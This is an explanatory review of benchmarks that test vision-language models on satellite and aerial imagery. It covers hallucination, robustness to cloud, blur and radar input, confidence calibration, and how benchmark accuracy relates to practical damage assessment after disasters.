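Suppose a model is asked how many ships are in an aerial image that shows three at a pier. It answers "three" and describes two white ships and a red one beside a crane. If the image has no crane, the answer is correct, but the explanation contains a hallucination, a statement that the image doesn't support. A model that answers "I can't tell" scores zero for accuracy but hasn't hallucinated.

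A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that always output "I can't tell" would be useless despite having a hallucination rate of zero.

The rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives four examples from models' reasoning. In one, a model describes a swing-like structure with a triangular roof that is not visible in the image. In the others, models overlook vehicles entering a car park, give the wrong colour for a basketball court and misjudge where a vehicle is. Only the first example involves an invented object, but researchers usually count wrong colours and positions as hallucinations too, and some count overlooked objects.

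### Five types of error

In *RSHallu*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish five types of mistake. Three are about whether objects exist, what they look like and how they relate to each other. The other two are about attributes of the whole image, such as whether it is in colour, and the kind of scene it shows. Mistakes about the whole image can lead to mistakes about objects. In one example, a model took a greyscale image for a colour one and then described farmland in the corner as ten buildings.

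Their test has 2,023 question-answer pairs on images from four existing datasets. Three experts wrote 1,080 of the pairs, and the rest came from one of those datasets, RSIEval. The experts added misleading questions, such as asking where the ship is in an image with no ship.

Experts graded 300 answers from each model. An answer got 1 point if it had no hallucination, 0 if it clearly had one and 0.5 if the expert couldn't decide. The model's average score is its hallucination-free rate.

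| Model | Object existence | Object attributes | Object relations | Image attributes | Scene | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86.6% | 51.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| VHM | 75.2% | 48.5% | 80.0% | 91.3% | 81.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 74.3% | 57.5% | 68.2% | 61.1% | 79.4% | 67.8% |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova | 79.5% | 48.5% | 54.2% | 72.7% | 87.0% | 67.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0% | 48.6% | 53.6% | 37.5% | 84.6% | 53.2% |
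| GeoChat | 41.7% | 37.5% | 48.3% | 75.0% | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| LHRS-Bot | 43.5% | 29.0% | 42.4% | 16.7% | 42.1% | 36.3% |

With 300 answers, the overall rates have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is too wide to rank the top four models. Scores on image attributes are much less certain because they rest on only about 20 answers per model. Still, the gap between mPLUG-Owl3 and VHM on those questions is too large to be due to chance. Little in a general model's training requires it to tell a colour satellite image from a panchromatic one.

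VHM's lead over GeoChat on object existence may come partly from training on questions about absent objects, but VHM also trained on far more overhead images.

These rates are closer to a measure of accuracy than their name suggests. If a model says there is no bridge when there is one, the answer counts as an error because it contradicts the reference, even though the model hasn't described anything absent from the image. The test is best understood as an accuracy test with many questions that are likely to lead models to describe things that aren't there.

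In *RSHallu*, measures against hallucination raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination-free rate, as graded by a model judge, from 50.07% to 60.90%. That is a gain of 10.8 percentage points, or 21.63% relative to the starting rate. The abstract gives the relative figure as percentage points, reporting an improvement of up to 21.63 points.

This took two changes to the prompt and no training. The model first described the image in one sentence, then received a warning that the question might mention objects that don't exist or attributes that don't match the image. The warning alone raised the scores of all three models tested by 4 to 7 points. The description alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 2 points, perhaps because a weak model's description adds errors of its own.

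Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2-VL on 30,000 questions, half of them misleading, which raised its rate from 70.4% to 77.3%. Qwen-VL-Max both wrote those questions and graded the results, so some of this gain may come from Qwen2-VL learning to answer the way Qwen-VL-Max does.

### The habit of saying "yes"

Models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether something is in an image. A common explanation, which Zhou and colleagues repeat, is that the models were trained mostly on questions about things that were there. A false "yes" can lead to further errors, because a language model builds on what it has already written. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, VHM wrongly began its answer with "Yes" and then gave the number and location of bridges that didn't exist. When they adjusted the token probabilities so that the answer began with "I", the model correctly judged whether there were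 bridges.

POPE tests models on everyday photographs. For each image, it asks about three objects that are present and three that are absent, according to *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The absent objects are random, common in general, or likely to appear alongside what is in the picture. For an overhead image of an empty harbour, "Is there a ship?" would be a much harder question than "Is there a volcano?"

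Balancing the answers stops the habit from raising the score, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model tends to report absent objects or miss present ones. Suppose two models answer 100 questions about present objects and 100 about absent ones.

| | Says "yes" when present | Says "yes" when absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 60% |
| Model B | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 60% |

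Model A invents objects, while model B overlooks them. *DO-Bench* (2026) notes that real models make both kinds of error, and that overall rates don't reveal the cause. The same problem affects *RSHallu*, where the warning and the one-sentence description together raised LLaVA-1.5's score on object existence from 66% to 83%. A model that simply answered "no" more often would also score higher on a test with many absent objects. Separate scores for present and absent objects would show whether this explains the gain.

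### When the target is absent

*OmniEarth* has a hallucination task in which a model must pick the one to four descriptions that fit the image. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest (75.8%), ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (62.0%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (61.4%) and GPT-4o (52.0%). The best specialised model, EarthDial, scored 37.8%.

A model can lose points without choosing a false description, because Fu and colleagues give half a point for an incomplete selection. GPT-4o's score of 52% therefore doesn't mean that it hallucinated 48% of the time. It would score 52% if it got 52% of the questions fully right and chose a false description in the other 48%, but also if it got 4% fully right and only left out a correct description in the other 96%. The task also measures whether models recognise false descriptions that someone else has written, not whether they write false descriptions themselves.

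Questions that ask for a box can be even more misleading, because they presuppose that the object is there. Most grounding benchmarks ask only about objects that are present, so they don't penalize a model for always drawing a box. To test models on absent objects, Chang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whether, Not Just Where*, took 37,763 queries from six grounding datasets and made a second version of each, replacing the target with something not in the image, such as a solar farm in a picture of an airport.

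| Model | Correct boxes, target present | Correct rejections, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38.65% | 23.24% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B after ordinary grounding training | 62.48% | 0.05% |
| GeoGround | 57.60% | 0.00% |
| Geo-R1-3B | 33.38% | 1.73% |
| LLaVA-7B | 4.90% | 55.36% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B after training by Chang and colleagues | 66.30% | 97.81% |

Ordinary training improved Qwen3-VL-2B's ability to find objects by 24 points but almost eliminated its ability to say when an object wasn't there. A standard grounding benchmark would show only the improvement. If half of a user's queries were about absent objects, the original model would be right 30.9% of the time and the trained one 31.3%.

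LLaVA rarely found objects that were present, so its 55% doesn't show that it can tell present objects from absent ones. Chang and colleagues also count an empty reply as a rejection, so some of LLaVA's rejections may be failures to answer.

Their own method assumes that a model asked repeatedly to locate the same object will draw its boxes in about the same place if the object is there, but scatter them if it isn't. They use this to check new queries about similar objects before adding them to the training data. They also add queries about very different objects, with "absent" as the correct answer. Nearly all the improvement in rejecting absent targets came from these queries. Without them, the trained model rejected only 2.23% of absent targets.

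The test has the same limitation as the training, because its absent targets also belong to clearly different categories. A model that rejects a request for a solar farm in an airport image may still draw a box when asked for a helicopter in an image with only small aeroplanes. Mistakes like that are harder for a user to notice.

### Errors in the explanation

*RSHBench* comes closer to measuring hallucination separately from accuracy. In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose 371 questions for it from LRS-VQA, MME-RealWorld, LHRS-Bench and the land-use dataset UCM. Models had to explain each answer step by step, using only what was visible, and say when the image wasn't enough to decide.

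Three model judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, then checked each response's explanation and answer for unsupported statements. A response counts as hallucinated if at least two judges flag it. It can contain factual errors, reasoning errors or both. Factual errors are wrong statements about objects, their attributes or their positions. Reasoning errors include invalid steps, contradictions and claims about function that the image can't support, such as calling a large white building a pharmaceutical factory.

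The last column gives the average accuracy on the full versions of LRS-VQA, MME-RealWorld's remote sensing part and LHRS-Bench, where available.

| Model | Any hallucination | Factual error | Reasoning error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.2% | 61.2% | 34.8% | 43.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.3% | 55.5% | 24.5% | – |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 52.0% | 51.5% | 29.1% | – |
| GeoZero | 49.9% | 49.9% | 29.7% | 45.6% |
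| GLM-4.6V | 49.6% | 48.8% | 22.9% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 48.8% | 29.7% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.7% | 46.9% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.4% | 46.9% | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| GeoZero with RADAR | 38.8% | 38.5% | 24.8% | 47.4% |

About half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 could have quite different rates.

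Almost every hallucinated response had a factual error, most often about what an object was or what it looked like. Reasoning errors rarely occurred alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that models first misread something in the image and then reason from the mistake. This is plausible, but their figures only show that the two errors occur together. The breakdown by type is also less reliable than the overall rate, because once a majority of judges has marked a response as hallucinated, a single judge's label is enough to assign it a type.

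Qwen3-VL-4B was 9 points more accurate than LLaVA-1.5-7B but hallucinated 13 points more often, possibly because it wrote longer explanations. If each statement has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with three statements has a 27% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9³), and one with ten statements has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Comparing the models' error rates per statement would show whether length explains the difference.

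Accuracy and hallucination still overlap, because *RSHBench* counts a wrong number or colour as a factual error. This means a wrong answer to a counting question is usually a hallucination by definition, unless the model declined to answer. The published results don't include how often each model declined, so a low hallucination rate could reflect accurate answers or frequent refusals.

RADAR, the researchers' own method, is designed to reduce these errors by zooming in. It compares where the model attends when answering the question with where it attends when describing the whole scene. RADAR uses the difference to choose where to crop the image, then repeats the process to zoom in further. If the model's attention is spread too widely, RADAR leaves the image whole. With GeoZero, RADAR cut the hallucination rate by 11 points but raised average accuracy by less than 2 points.

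### Can the judges see what is there?

A model that grades answers for correctness can compare them with a reference. Judging hallucinations is harder. If the reference is "three ships" and the answer also mentions a crane, the judge has to check the image itself. It has some of the same weaknesses as the model it is judging, so if both mistake a shadow for a hangar, the judge will miss the error.

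Zhou and colleagues tried two judges. One, Qwen-VL-Max, received the image, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and had to reason step by step. Its overall rates differed from the experts' by 3.8 points on average. But it was harsher than the experts on object relations for all seven models, by an average of 17 points, and more lenient on object existence for four of them, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall rates. Comparing average rates also doesn't show how often the judge and the experts agreed about a given answer.

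The other judge was a small version of Qwen2-VL that ran locally and didn't receive the reference answer. After training on about 14,000 invented examples, it correctly classified 87% of similar examples that it hadn't seen. But it missed many hallucinations in answers from real models, overestimating the hallucination-free rate for all seven models, by 14 points on average. In one case, the judge accepted a model's false description of a fast-moving ship and its wake. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the question had misled the judge too.

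For *RSHBench*, Liu and colleagues compared the judges' labels for 100 responses with labels from people. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the majority of judges, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 0.89 | 94.8% |
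| Qwen3-Max | 75% | 0.50 | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 0.32 | 81.1% |

GPT-5.2 did very well. The table doesn't show how well the majority vote did, although the published rates depend on it. The other two judges can outvote GPT-5.2, so the vote may be less reliable than GPT-5.2 alone.

The 100 responses also seem to have been unusual. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max disagree, one of them must be in the minority, so the last column implies that they disagreed on about 12% of all responses. They must have disagreed on at least 20% of the sample, since one matched people 95 times and the other 75. The sample may have contained a larger share of borderline cases than the full set, and the judges may do better on the rest.

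The choice of judge can change which model appears to hallucinate more. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 48.5% of its responses and Qwen3-VL-4B in 64.2%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 66.6% for LLaVA and 56.9% for Qwen. GPT-5.2's agreement with people makes its ranking more credible.

Measured hallucination rates can also depend heavily on how much detail the judge is shown. In a further experiment, when a question was about a particular region, Liu and colleagues gave the judges an enlarged crop of it and the full image with the region marked. The hallucination rate that Gemini 3 Pro found for Gemini 2.5 Pro then rose from 45.3% to 61.5%, and the rates it found for five other models rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. Before it had the crops, it had apparently accepted many statements that it later rejected.

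Liu and colleagues instead conclude that hallucinations persist when the image is cropped to the relevant region, so irrelevant surroundings can't be the only cause. But they describe giving the crops to the judges, not to the models that answered the questions. The experiment therefore tests how well the judges detect hallucinations rather than the models' tendency to produce them.

The rates from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max changed by no more than 3 points. A better view may have made little difference because both judges could already see enough in the full image, or because they relied mainly on the reference answer. Testing the judges on text alone would help distinguish these explanations. If a judge's verdicts stayed the same without the image, it would be checking answers against the reference rather than the image.

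## Do answers hold up under cloud, blur and unfamiliar sensors?

Most benchmark images are clear, but a real satellite image may be hazy, blurred or partly hidden by cloud. To measure how much this matters, a tester asks a model the same questions about clean images and altered copies, then compares the scores:

drop = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images

Judging how well a model copes with altered images requires its score on the clean ones too. A model that gets 45% on blurred images may have fallen from 80% on the clean ones, in which case the blur is the problem, or it may get 45% on both because the questions are simply hard for it.

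A small drop in score can also mislead. Suppose a model scores 60% with clean images, 56% with hazy ones and 55% with no image at all. Haze lowers the score by only 4 points, but that is most of the 5 points that the clean images added.

### Twelve ways to spoil an image

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) alters images from existing datasets in 12 ways, each at five levels of severity. Three imitate weather and lighting: cloud, haze, and changes in brightness and contrast. Six imitate faults in the sensor or the stored file: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, compression, and missing strips of data. The last three rotate, rescale or shift the image.

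Li and colleagues used four of the benchmark's six tasks to test models that can write answers. The table gives these models' accuracy on clean images and their average accuracy on altered ones for three of the four tasks. Li and colleagues left out the last three alterations for VQA and grounding because these can change what the image shows.

| Model | Scene type: clean / altered | VQA: clean / altered | Grounding: clean / altered |
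|---|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | 65.9% / 61.7% | 56.6% / 55.1% | 19.0% / 16.7% |
| VHM | 80.6% / 76.7% | 61.7% / 60.9% | 37.2% / 34.7% |
| SkySenseGPT | 87.4% / 82.7% | 60.2% / 58.9% | – |
| LHRS-Bot | 87.8% / 82.8% | 35.7% / 35.6% | – |
| GeoGround | – | – | 75.9% / 72.5% |
| Falcon | – | 33.3% / 32.7% | 73.3% / 67.7% |

These drops are small compared with those of image models trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which lost between 12 and 29 points when identifying scene types. Li and colleagues suggest that training with text makes a model less sensitive to fine, local damage in an image.

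But the averages obscure the large effect of motion blur, which lowered the five language-based models' scores on scene types by 17 to 24 points. Cloud and rotation each lowered every model's score by 1 point at most. Rotation should make little difference, since an overhead image has no right way up. The result for cloud probably depends on the task, because an airport is still recognisable when cloud hides part of it. Cloud could easily make a count of the aircraft there wrong, but the benchmark has no separate counting task.

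LHRS-Bot scored 35.72% on VQA with clean images and exactly the same under seven of the nine alterations. Most of its answers to these questions probably don't depend on the image, although Li and colleagues describe the model as less sensitive to corruption. It does use images to identify scene types, where motion blur lowered its score by 20 points. Running the VQA questions without images would show whether its answers depend on them.

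Drops in percentage points also make weak models look more robust than they are. GeoChat started at only 19 points on grounding, so its 2.2-point drop was a loss of 12% of its correct boxes. GeoGround dropped 3.4 points, but this was only 4% of its correct boxes.

All the images in this test are optical. The language-based models are all specialised ones from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how well the general models of late 2026 perform on blurred images.

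### When only the final score is known

*OmniEarth* includes questions about degraded images. Eight of the ten general models scored above 40% on these, and the best of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 48.2%. The specialised models scored between 23.6% and 39.6%. The paper's text puts them all below 30%, but its table lists 37.8% for VHM and 39.6% for one version of EarthDial. GeoRSCLIP, the model that only matches texts to images, scored highest overall at 57.8%.

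Fu and colleagues conclude that performance drops significantly on degraded images, but they give no scores for the same questions on clean images. GeoRSCLIP was also the best model at naming scene types, a task that draws on the same fMoW dataset. The degraded-image scores may therefore largely reflect how well each model recognises scenes in general.

In another of their tasks, models judge whether an image is usable and identify what is wrong with it, such as cloud, haze or snow. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest, at 67.8%. Fu and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness, but noticing a cloud is a different ability from answering correctly despite it. GeoRSCLIP, the best model on the degraded images, had the second-lowest score on this task, 24.0%.

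*RRS-10K* (2026), a benchmark of rarely photographed kinds of scene, reports much higher scores. GPT-4o scored 80.0% on its noisy images and 81.8% on its partly hidden ones, compared with 46.4% on *OmniEarth*'s degraded images. Such a large gap for a single model suggests that these scores depend on the questions at least as much as on the image damage.

*RemoteShield* (2026) reports that specialised models perform markedly worse when images are cloudy or foggy and instructions are vague. As a remedy, it proposes training a model to respond consistently to clean and degraded versions of the same input. Evaluations still need to check accuracy as well as consistency, because a model can learn to give the same wrong answer to both versions.

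### Haze weakens information and thick cloud removes it

Fu and colleagues simulate haze with a standard formula:

I′ = I × t + A × (1 − t)

I is a pixel's brightness in the clean image, t is the share of light that gets through, and A is the brightness of the haze. Suppose the haze is white (A = 1) and 40% of the light gets through:

- A dark roof with a brightness of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.68.
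- A pale road with a brightness of 0.6 becomes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.84.

The difference between roof and road shrinks from 0.4 to 0.16, but a good model could still use it. Under opaque cloud, t is zero and both pixels become 1, so the image no longer contains the answer to a question about that roof.

When thick cloud hides the evidence needed to answer a question, the best response is to say so. A benchmark that still uses the answer from the clear image as its reference will mark this response wrong and reward a lucky guess. A large drop in accuracy under thick cloud may therefore be what a careful model should show.

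### Can models tell what is wrong with an image?

To decline for the right reason, a model must first notice the defect. *SenseBench* tests this with 10,815 items covering 22 kinds of defect. Software adds most of the defects to clean images at a known strength, which determines the correct answers. Cloud and radar speckle are hard to imitate, so the benchmark uses real images with those defects.

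The questions cover whether there is a defect, what kind it is, and how severe it is on a three-level scale. The last two columns compare images with one defect and images with several.

| | Is there a defect? | Which kind? | How severe? | One defect | Several defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 88.6% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.2% | 80.2% | 59.9% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
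| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.9% | 63.7% | 60.2% | 65.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% | 64.2% | 41.5% |
| EarthDial | 59.0% | 48.1% | 30.3% | 48.9% | 20.5% |
| GeoChat | 46.1% | 29.8% | 20.9% | 33.6% | 33.5% |

Gemini noticed defects almost as often as people did but judged their severity much less accurately. This matters in practice because severity determines whether an image is still usable. People agreed with the software's labels about nine times in ten, even on severity, which shows that the questions are fair.

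In *SenseBench*, Gemini lost 38 points when an image had several defects, but Qwen3-VL-32B lost only 8 and people lost none, so the collapse the paper describes is not general. Gemini also scored about the same on everyday defects, such as blur (79.5%), and on those typical of satellite images (80.1%), which contradicts the paper's claim that no model handles both equally well. The claim does hold for Qwen3-VL-32B, which scored 70.1% on the first group and 56.4% on the second.

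In a second test, models write a report on the image's quality, and a model judge compares it with a reference text. GPT-5.4 scored 4.87 out of 6, Ovis2.5-9B 4.75 and people 5.19. But Ovis answered only 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Ovis may be better at describing defects than at choosing options, or the judge may score well-written reports too highly.

The separate marks point towards the second explanation for at least some models. InternVL3.5-8B got 1.74 out of 2 for avoiding unsupported statements but 0.85 for correctness. *SenseBench* calls this a "fluency illusion", in which the reports read well but often name the wrong defect or severity, for instance by mistaking radar speckle for ordinary noise.

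### What a model receives from a radar image

Fu and colleagues use a logarithmic scale for radar images, which helps keep weak echoes visible. They convert each echo's amplitude A to decibels, 10 × log₁₀(A²), and then to a shade of grey from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Amplitudes of 1, 10 and 100 become 0, 20 and 40 decibels. If the scale runs from 0 to 40 decibels, the three echoes get the shades 0, 128 and 255. Without the logarithm they would get about 3, 26 and 255, and the first two would both look black.

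The software sets the limits for each scene by cutting off the darkest 2% and the brightest 2% of pixels. A field that returns 0 decibels therefore has a shade of 170, a light grey, in a scene with limits of −20 and 10, but about 43, nearly black, in one with limits of −5 and 25. A model given only the picture can't recover how strong the echo was. The conversion also discards the phase of the returning wave, which specialists compare between two satellite passes to measure ground movement.

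A tester can show a multispectral image in the usual red, green and blue bands, or substitute other bands to make a false-colour picture. A common version shows near-infrared as red, so healthy plants look bright red. Fu and colleagues chose unusual bands at random for *OmniEarth*'s false-colour images, so a given colour has no fixed meaning.

General models can usually recognise what type of image they are given. GPT-4o told optical, radar, night-time and false-colour images apart 87.1% of the time. But a model that recognises the type of image can't necessarily interpret what it shows.

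### Matching and reading radar images

One *OmniEarth* task comes closer to testing whether models understand radar. The model sees an optical image and three radar images, and must pick the radar image that shows the same place as the optical one or say that none does. If the four answers are equally common, guessing scores 25%.

GPT-4o got 73.2% of the 300 questions right, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 63.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 57.2%. The best open general model reached 48.8%. All the specialised models scored between 20.0% and 27.6%, so they were probably answering at random.

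GPT-4o clearly found something that the two kinds of image have in common. How much this shows about its understanding depends on the wrong candidates. If the optical image shows a harbour and two of the radar images show farmland, the outline of the coast is enough to find the match. Three radar images of similar harbours would be a far better test. A separate score for cases without a match would also help, because a model that always picks the most similar image gets all of those wrong.

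Locating objects in radar images remains difficult. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports poor results when models must find one or several objects from a description. In *XLSAR-Bench*, both general and specialised models also had trouble recognising small targets in large radar scenes.

Training on radar images appears to help with questions about them. *Earth-OneVision*, a small model trained on several kinds of sensor, scored 80.7% on the radar question-answering task in the SARLANG-Bench benchmark. Without a text-only score, from the same questions asked with no image, it is hard to say how much of this comes from reading the radar images.

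### Do extra bands help?

Herzog and colleagues tested this directly with two specialised models that accept more than three bands. They gave each model the same questions twice, first with only the visible bands and then with the additional data. The multiple-choice questions have four options.

| Model and input | Yes/no questions | Multiple choice | Location (mean IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthDial, visible bands | 58.4% | 32.9% | 7.1% |
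| EarthDial, 12 bands | 44.1% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| EarthMind, visible bands | 57.9% | 34.3% | 12.1% |
| EarthMind, 12 bands and radar | 57.8% | 35.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, visible bands | 60.4% | 34.9% | 31.7% |

The extra data helped EarthMind a little with location and hardly at all with the questions. EarthDial got much worse. Its score of 8.4% is far below chance, so the unfamiliar input probably stopped it from giving usable answers. Herzog and colleagues explain that both models had trained mostly on ordinary colour images and had never learned to use the other bands.

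They attribute GPT-5.2's low scores to its lack of those bands. This can't be the whole explanation, because EarthMind had all the bands and did no better on the questions.

Herzog and colleagues then adapted InternVL3-1B, a general model with 1 billion parameters, to take radar and multispectral input, and trained it on their dataset. Its multiple-choice score rose from 26.8% to 65.8%. They see this as evidence that the earlier models were limited by their training data rather than their design. But the model also learned the benchmark's question templates and land-cover classes. Training the same model on only the visible bands would show how much of the gain came from the radar and extra spectral bands.

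### Height maps

Shrubs, young trees and mature forest can look almost the same from above while differing greatly in height. In *Beyond Appearance*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models an aerial image beside a map of canopy height from airborne laser scanning, with a colour bar showing the heights in metres. Their benchmark has 1,534 questions of 17 types, from reading the height at a point to choosing a site that is open but sheltered.

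The map consistently improved answers about height. On questions that required a decision, it led to small gains, no change or losses compared with the aerial image alone.

The first result is nearly inevitable, since a photograph from above contains little information about height. The second could mean either that models ignore the map or that they don't need it. Huang and colleagues tried to exclude questions that could be answered from appearance alone. They also altered the height data in ways that should have changed the answer, but models often gave the same answer as before. This is evidence that models underuse the map.

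The hardest type of decision required models to combine both sources, for example to find the forest area with a mean canopy height between 8.0 and 9.5 m. Gemini 3 Flash got 32.0% of these questions right, compared with 89.1% of those about choosing a site.

Huang and colleagues also presented the heights in other ways, to find out where models fail:

1. **As a coloured map.** The model must read the height, connect it to the right place and use it.
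2. **Through a tool.** The model picks a point or an area, and software returns the height in metres. Six of the seven models that could use the tool improved, by between 2.2 and 15.9 points.
3. **As text.** The question states the relevant heights for each candidate area. The same seven models scored 16.0 to 34.5 points higher than with the tool.

The large gain in the last step suggests that models often match a height to the wrong place. InternVL3.5-14B, the only model that got worse with the tool, typically queried the height at a point 72 pixels from the right one. Someone who already has measurements for each area should therefore give a model the numbers rather than a coloured map. Even with the heights in the text, models made many wrong decisions.

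### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A less accurate model can still be useful on poor images if its confidence scores show which answers are doubtful. Two common measures are stated confidence, the number a model writes when prompted for its confidence, and internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. If a measure is reliable, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

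Few studies measure whether a model's confidence falls as an overhead image gets worse. There is some evidence on when models decline to answer. In *CHOICE*, GPT-4o often chose "can't judge" when asked about population, while models trained to draw boxes rarely rejected requests for absent objects. Neither result shows how confidence changes with image quality. The results below come from other kinds of image, mostly everyday photographs.

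Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to identify an object in a red box, with four options. They used the same formula as for haze, with

t = e^(−3.912 × z / V)

where z is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, both in metres. An object exactly at the limit of visibility sends only 2% of its light through the fog.

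Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 m. At 2 m, the models did no better than chance. Four of the five got only about a quarter of their answers right, yet their average internal confidence was between 68% and 84%, and their stated confidence between 61% and 100%.

The same models did much better when they could decline to answer. Given the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", they began to decline at about the visibility where accuracy fell, or slightly before. When the option was "I don't know", one model was late to decline. So a model's stated confidence can be useless even if the model would decline when given a suitable option.

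Fauzan and Surya also tested the five levels of fog from ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions. These levels correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 m, and they changed accuracy by no more than 5 points. If the haze in *REOBench* is equally mild, the small drops in accuracy on that benchmark don't show how well models perform in thick haze. In a satellite image, unlike in a street scene, everything on the ground is about equally far from the camera, so haze doesn't leave a clear foreground.

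Other tests on general images also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average internal confidence of 99.9% on 2,000 everyday questions but got only 55.6% of them right. On another dataset, its confidence was again near 100% and its accuracy was 91.1%, a much smaller gap, but only because the questions were easier. Because confidence was near 100% on both datasets, it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. According to the paper, the method used to compute confidence for short answers may be partly responsible for the high values.

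*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer typically has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *VL-Calibration* (2026) cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 42 to 10 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-4B by training the model to estimate its confidence in its visual perception and its reasoning separately.

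A similar test for Earth observation could use real clouds, because satellites photograph the same places repeatedly. It would also need a different scoring method. Suppose 40 of 100 questions are about objects hidden by cloud, and two models each get 54 of the other 60 right. The first model guesses on the 40 hidden objects and gets 10 right, while the second declines to answer any of them.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy |
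|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% |
| Model that declines | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54% |

Accuracy favours the first model, which gave six times as many wrong answers. Reporting wrong and declined answers separately would reveal the difference.

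## Do benchmark scores predict performance on practical work?

In a benchmark, a model might be given images of a town before and after an earthquake and asked how many buildings collapsed. Whoever wrote the question has already chosen the two images, checked that they show the same place and ruled out cases with no clear answer.

An analyst assessing damage from a real earthquake has to choose suitable images and align them. The newest clear image may predate an aftershock, and the "before" image may be so old that a factory demolished before the earthquake looks like earthquake damage. If the two images are 10 m out of line, a house in one can overlap its neighbour in the other. The analyst then has to map and measure the damage, say which districts were under cloud, and decide what to do about doubtful buildings. That decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A rescue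 team may accept ten wasted visits to avoid missing one collapsed building, but an office that pays reconstruction grants may not accept that many false alarms.

### When damage is rare

Suppose a model finds 90% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 10% of undamaged ones. A town has 10,000 buildings, and 2% of them are damaged:

- The model finds 180 of the 200 damaged buildings.
- It also flags 980 of the 9,800 undamaged ones.
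- The share of its flags that are right is 180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 16%.

An official who counted the flags would report 1,160 damaged buildings, almost six times the true number. The model's accuracy is still 90%, the same as on a test in which half the buildings are damaged. On that test, 90% of its flags would be correct. In the town, a model that never reported damage would be 98% accurate.

Rare damage can also change which of two models is the better choice.

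| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings found | 90% | 60% |
| Undamaged buildings flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Accuracy when half the buildings are damaged | 90% | 79.5% |
| Damaged buildings missed in the town | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms in the town | 980 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right in the town | 16% | 55% |

Model A ranks first on a balanced benchmark. In the town, it finds 60 more damaged buildings than model B but raises 882 more false alarms. Model A is the better choice only if missing a damaged building is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. To choose between the models, a user needs each one's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and an estimate of how common damage is.

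### Tests built around disasters

DisasterM3 (2025) is a dataset for damage assessment. According to *DisasterAgent* (2026), which uses it as a test, the dataset contains 26,988 satellite images from before and after 36 disasters on five continents, with 123,010 instructions and answers. The tasks include recognising what is in the scene, measuring damage, writing a long description and recommending repairs.

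*DisasterAgent* grades descriptions from 0 to 5 on three criteria: whether the damage they report is right, how much of the real damage they mention, and whether the facts are correct. Separate scores for false and missed damage are useful because users can weigh each kind of error by how much it matters to them. But the model receives a matching pair of images, so the test leaves out much of the analyst's preparation.

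Several of the same researchers went further with DORA, a benchmark for agents. *Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 515 tasks, which experts wrote about 45 real disasters. In one task, an earthquake in Japan has destroyed a kindergarten, and the agent must find the shortest undamaged route from it to a hospital or clinic. The agent has to detect damaged roads, build a network from the intact ones, look up the hospitals and compare routes. Agents can use 108 tools, including 31 trained programs that outline things such as floods and damaged buildings.

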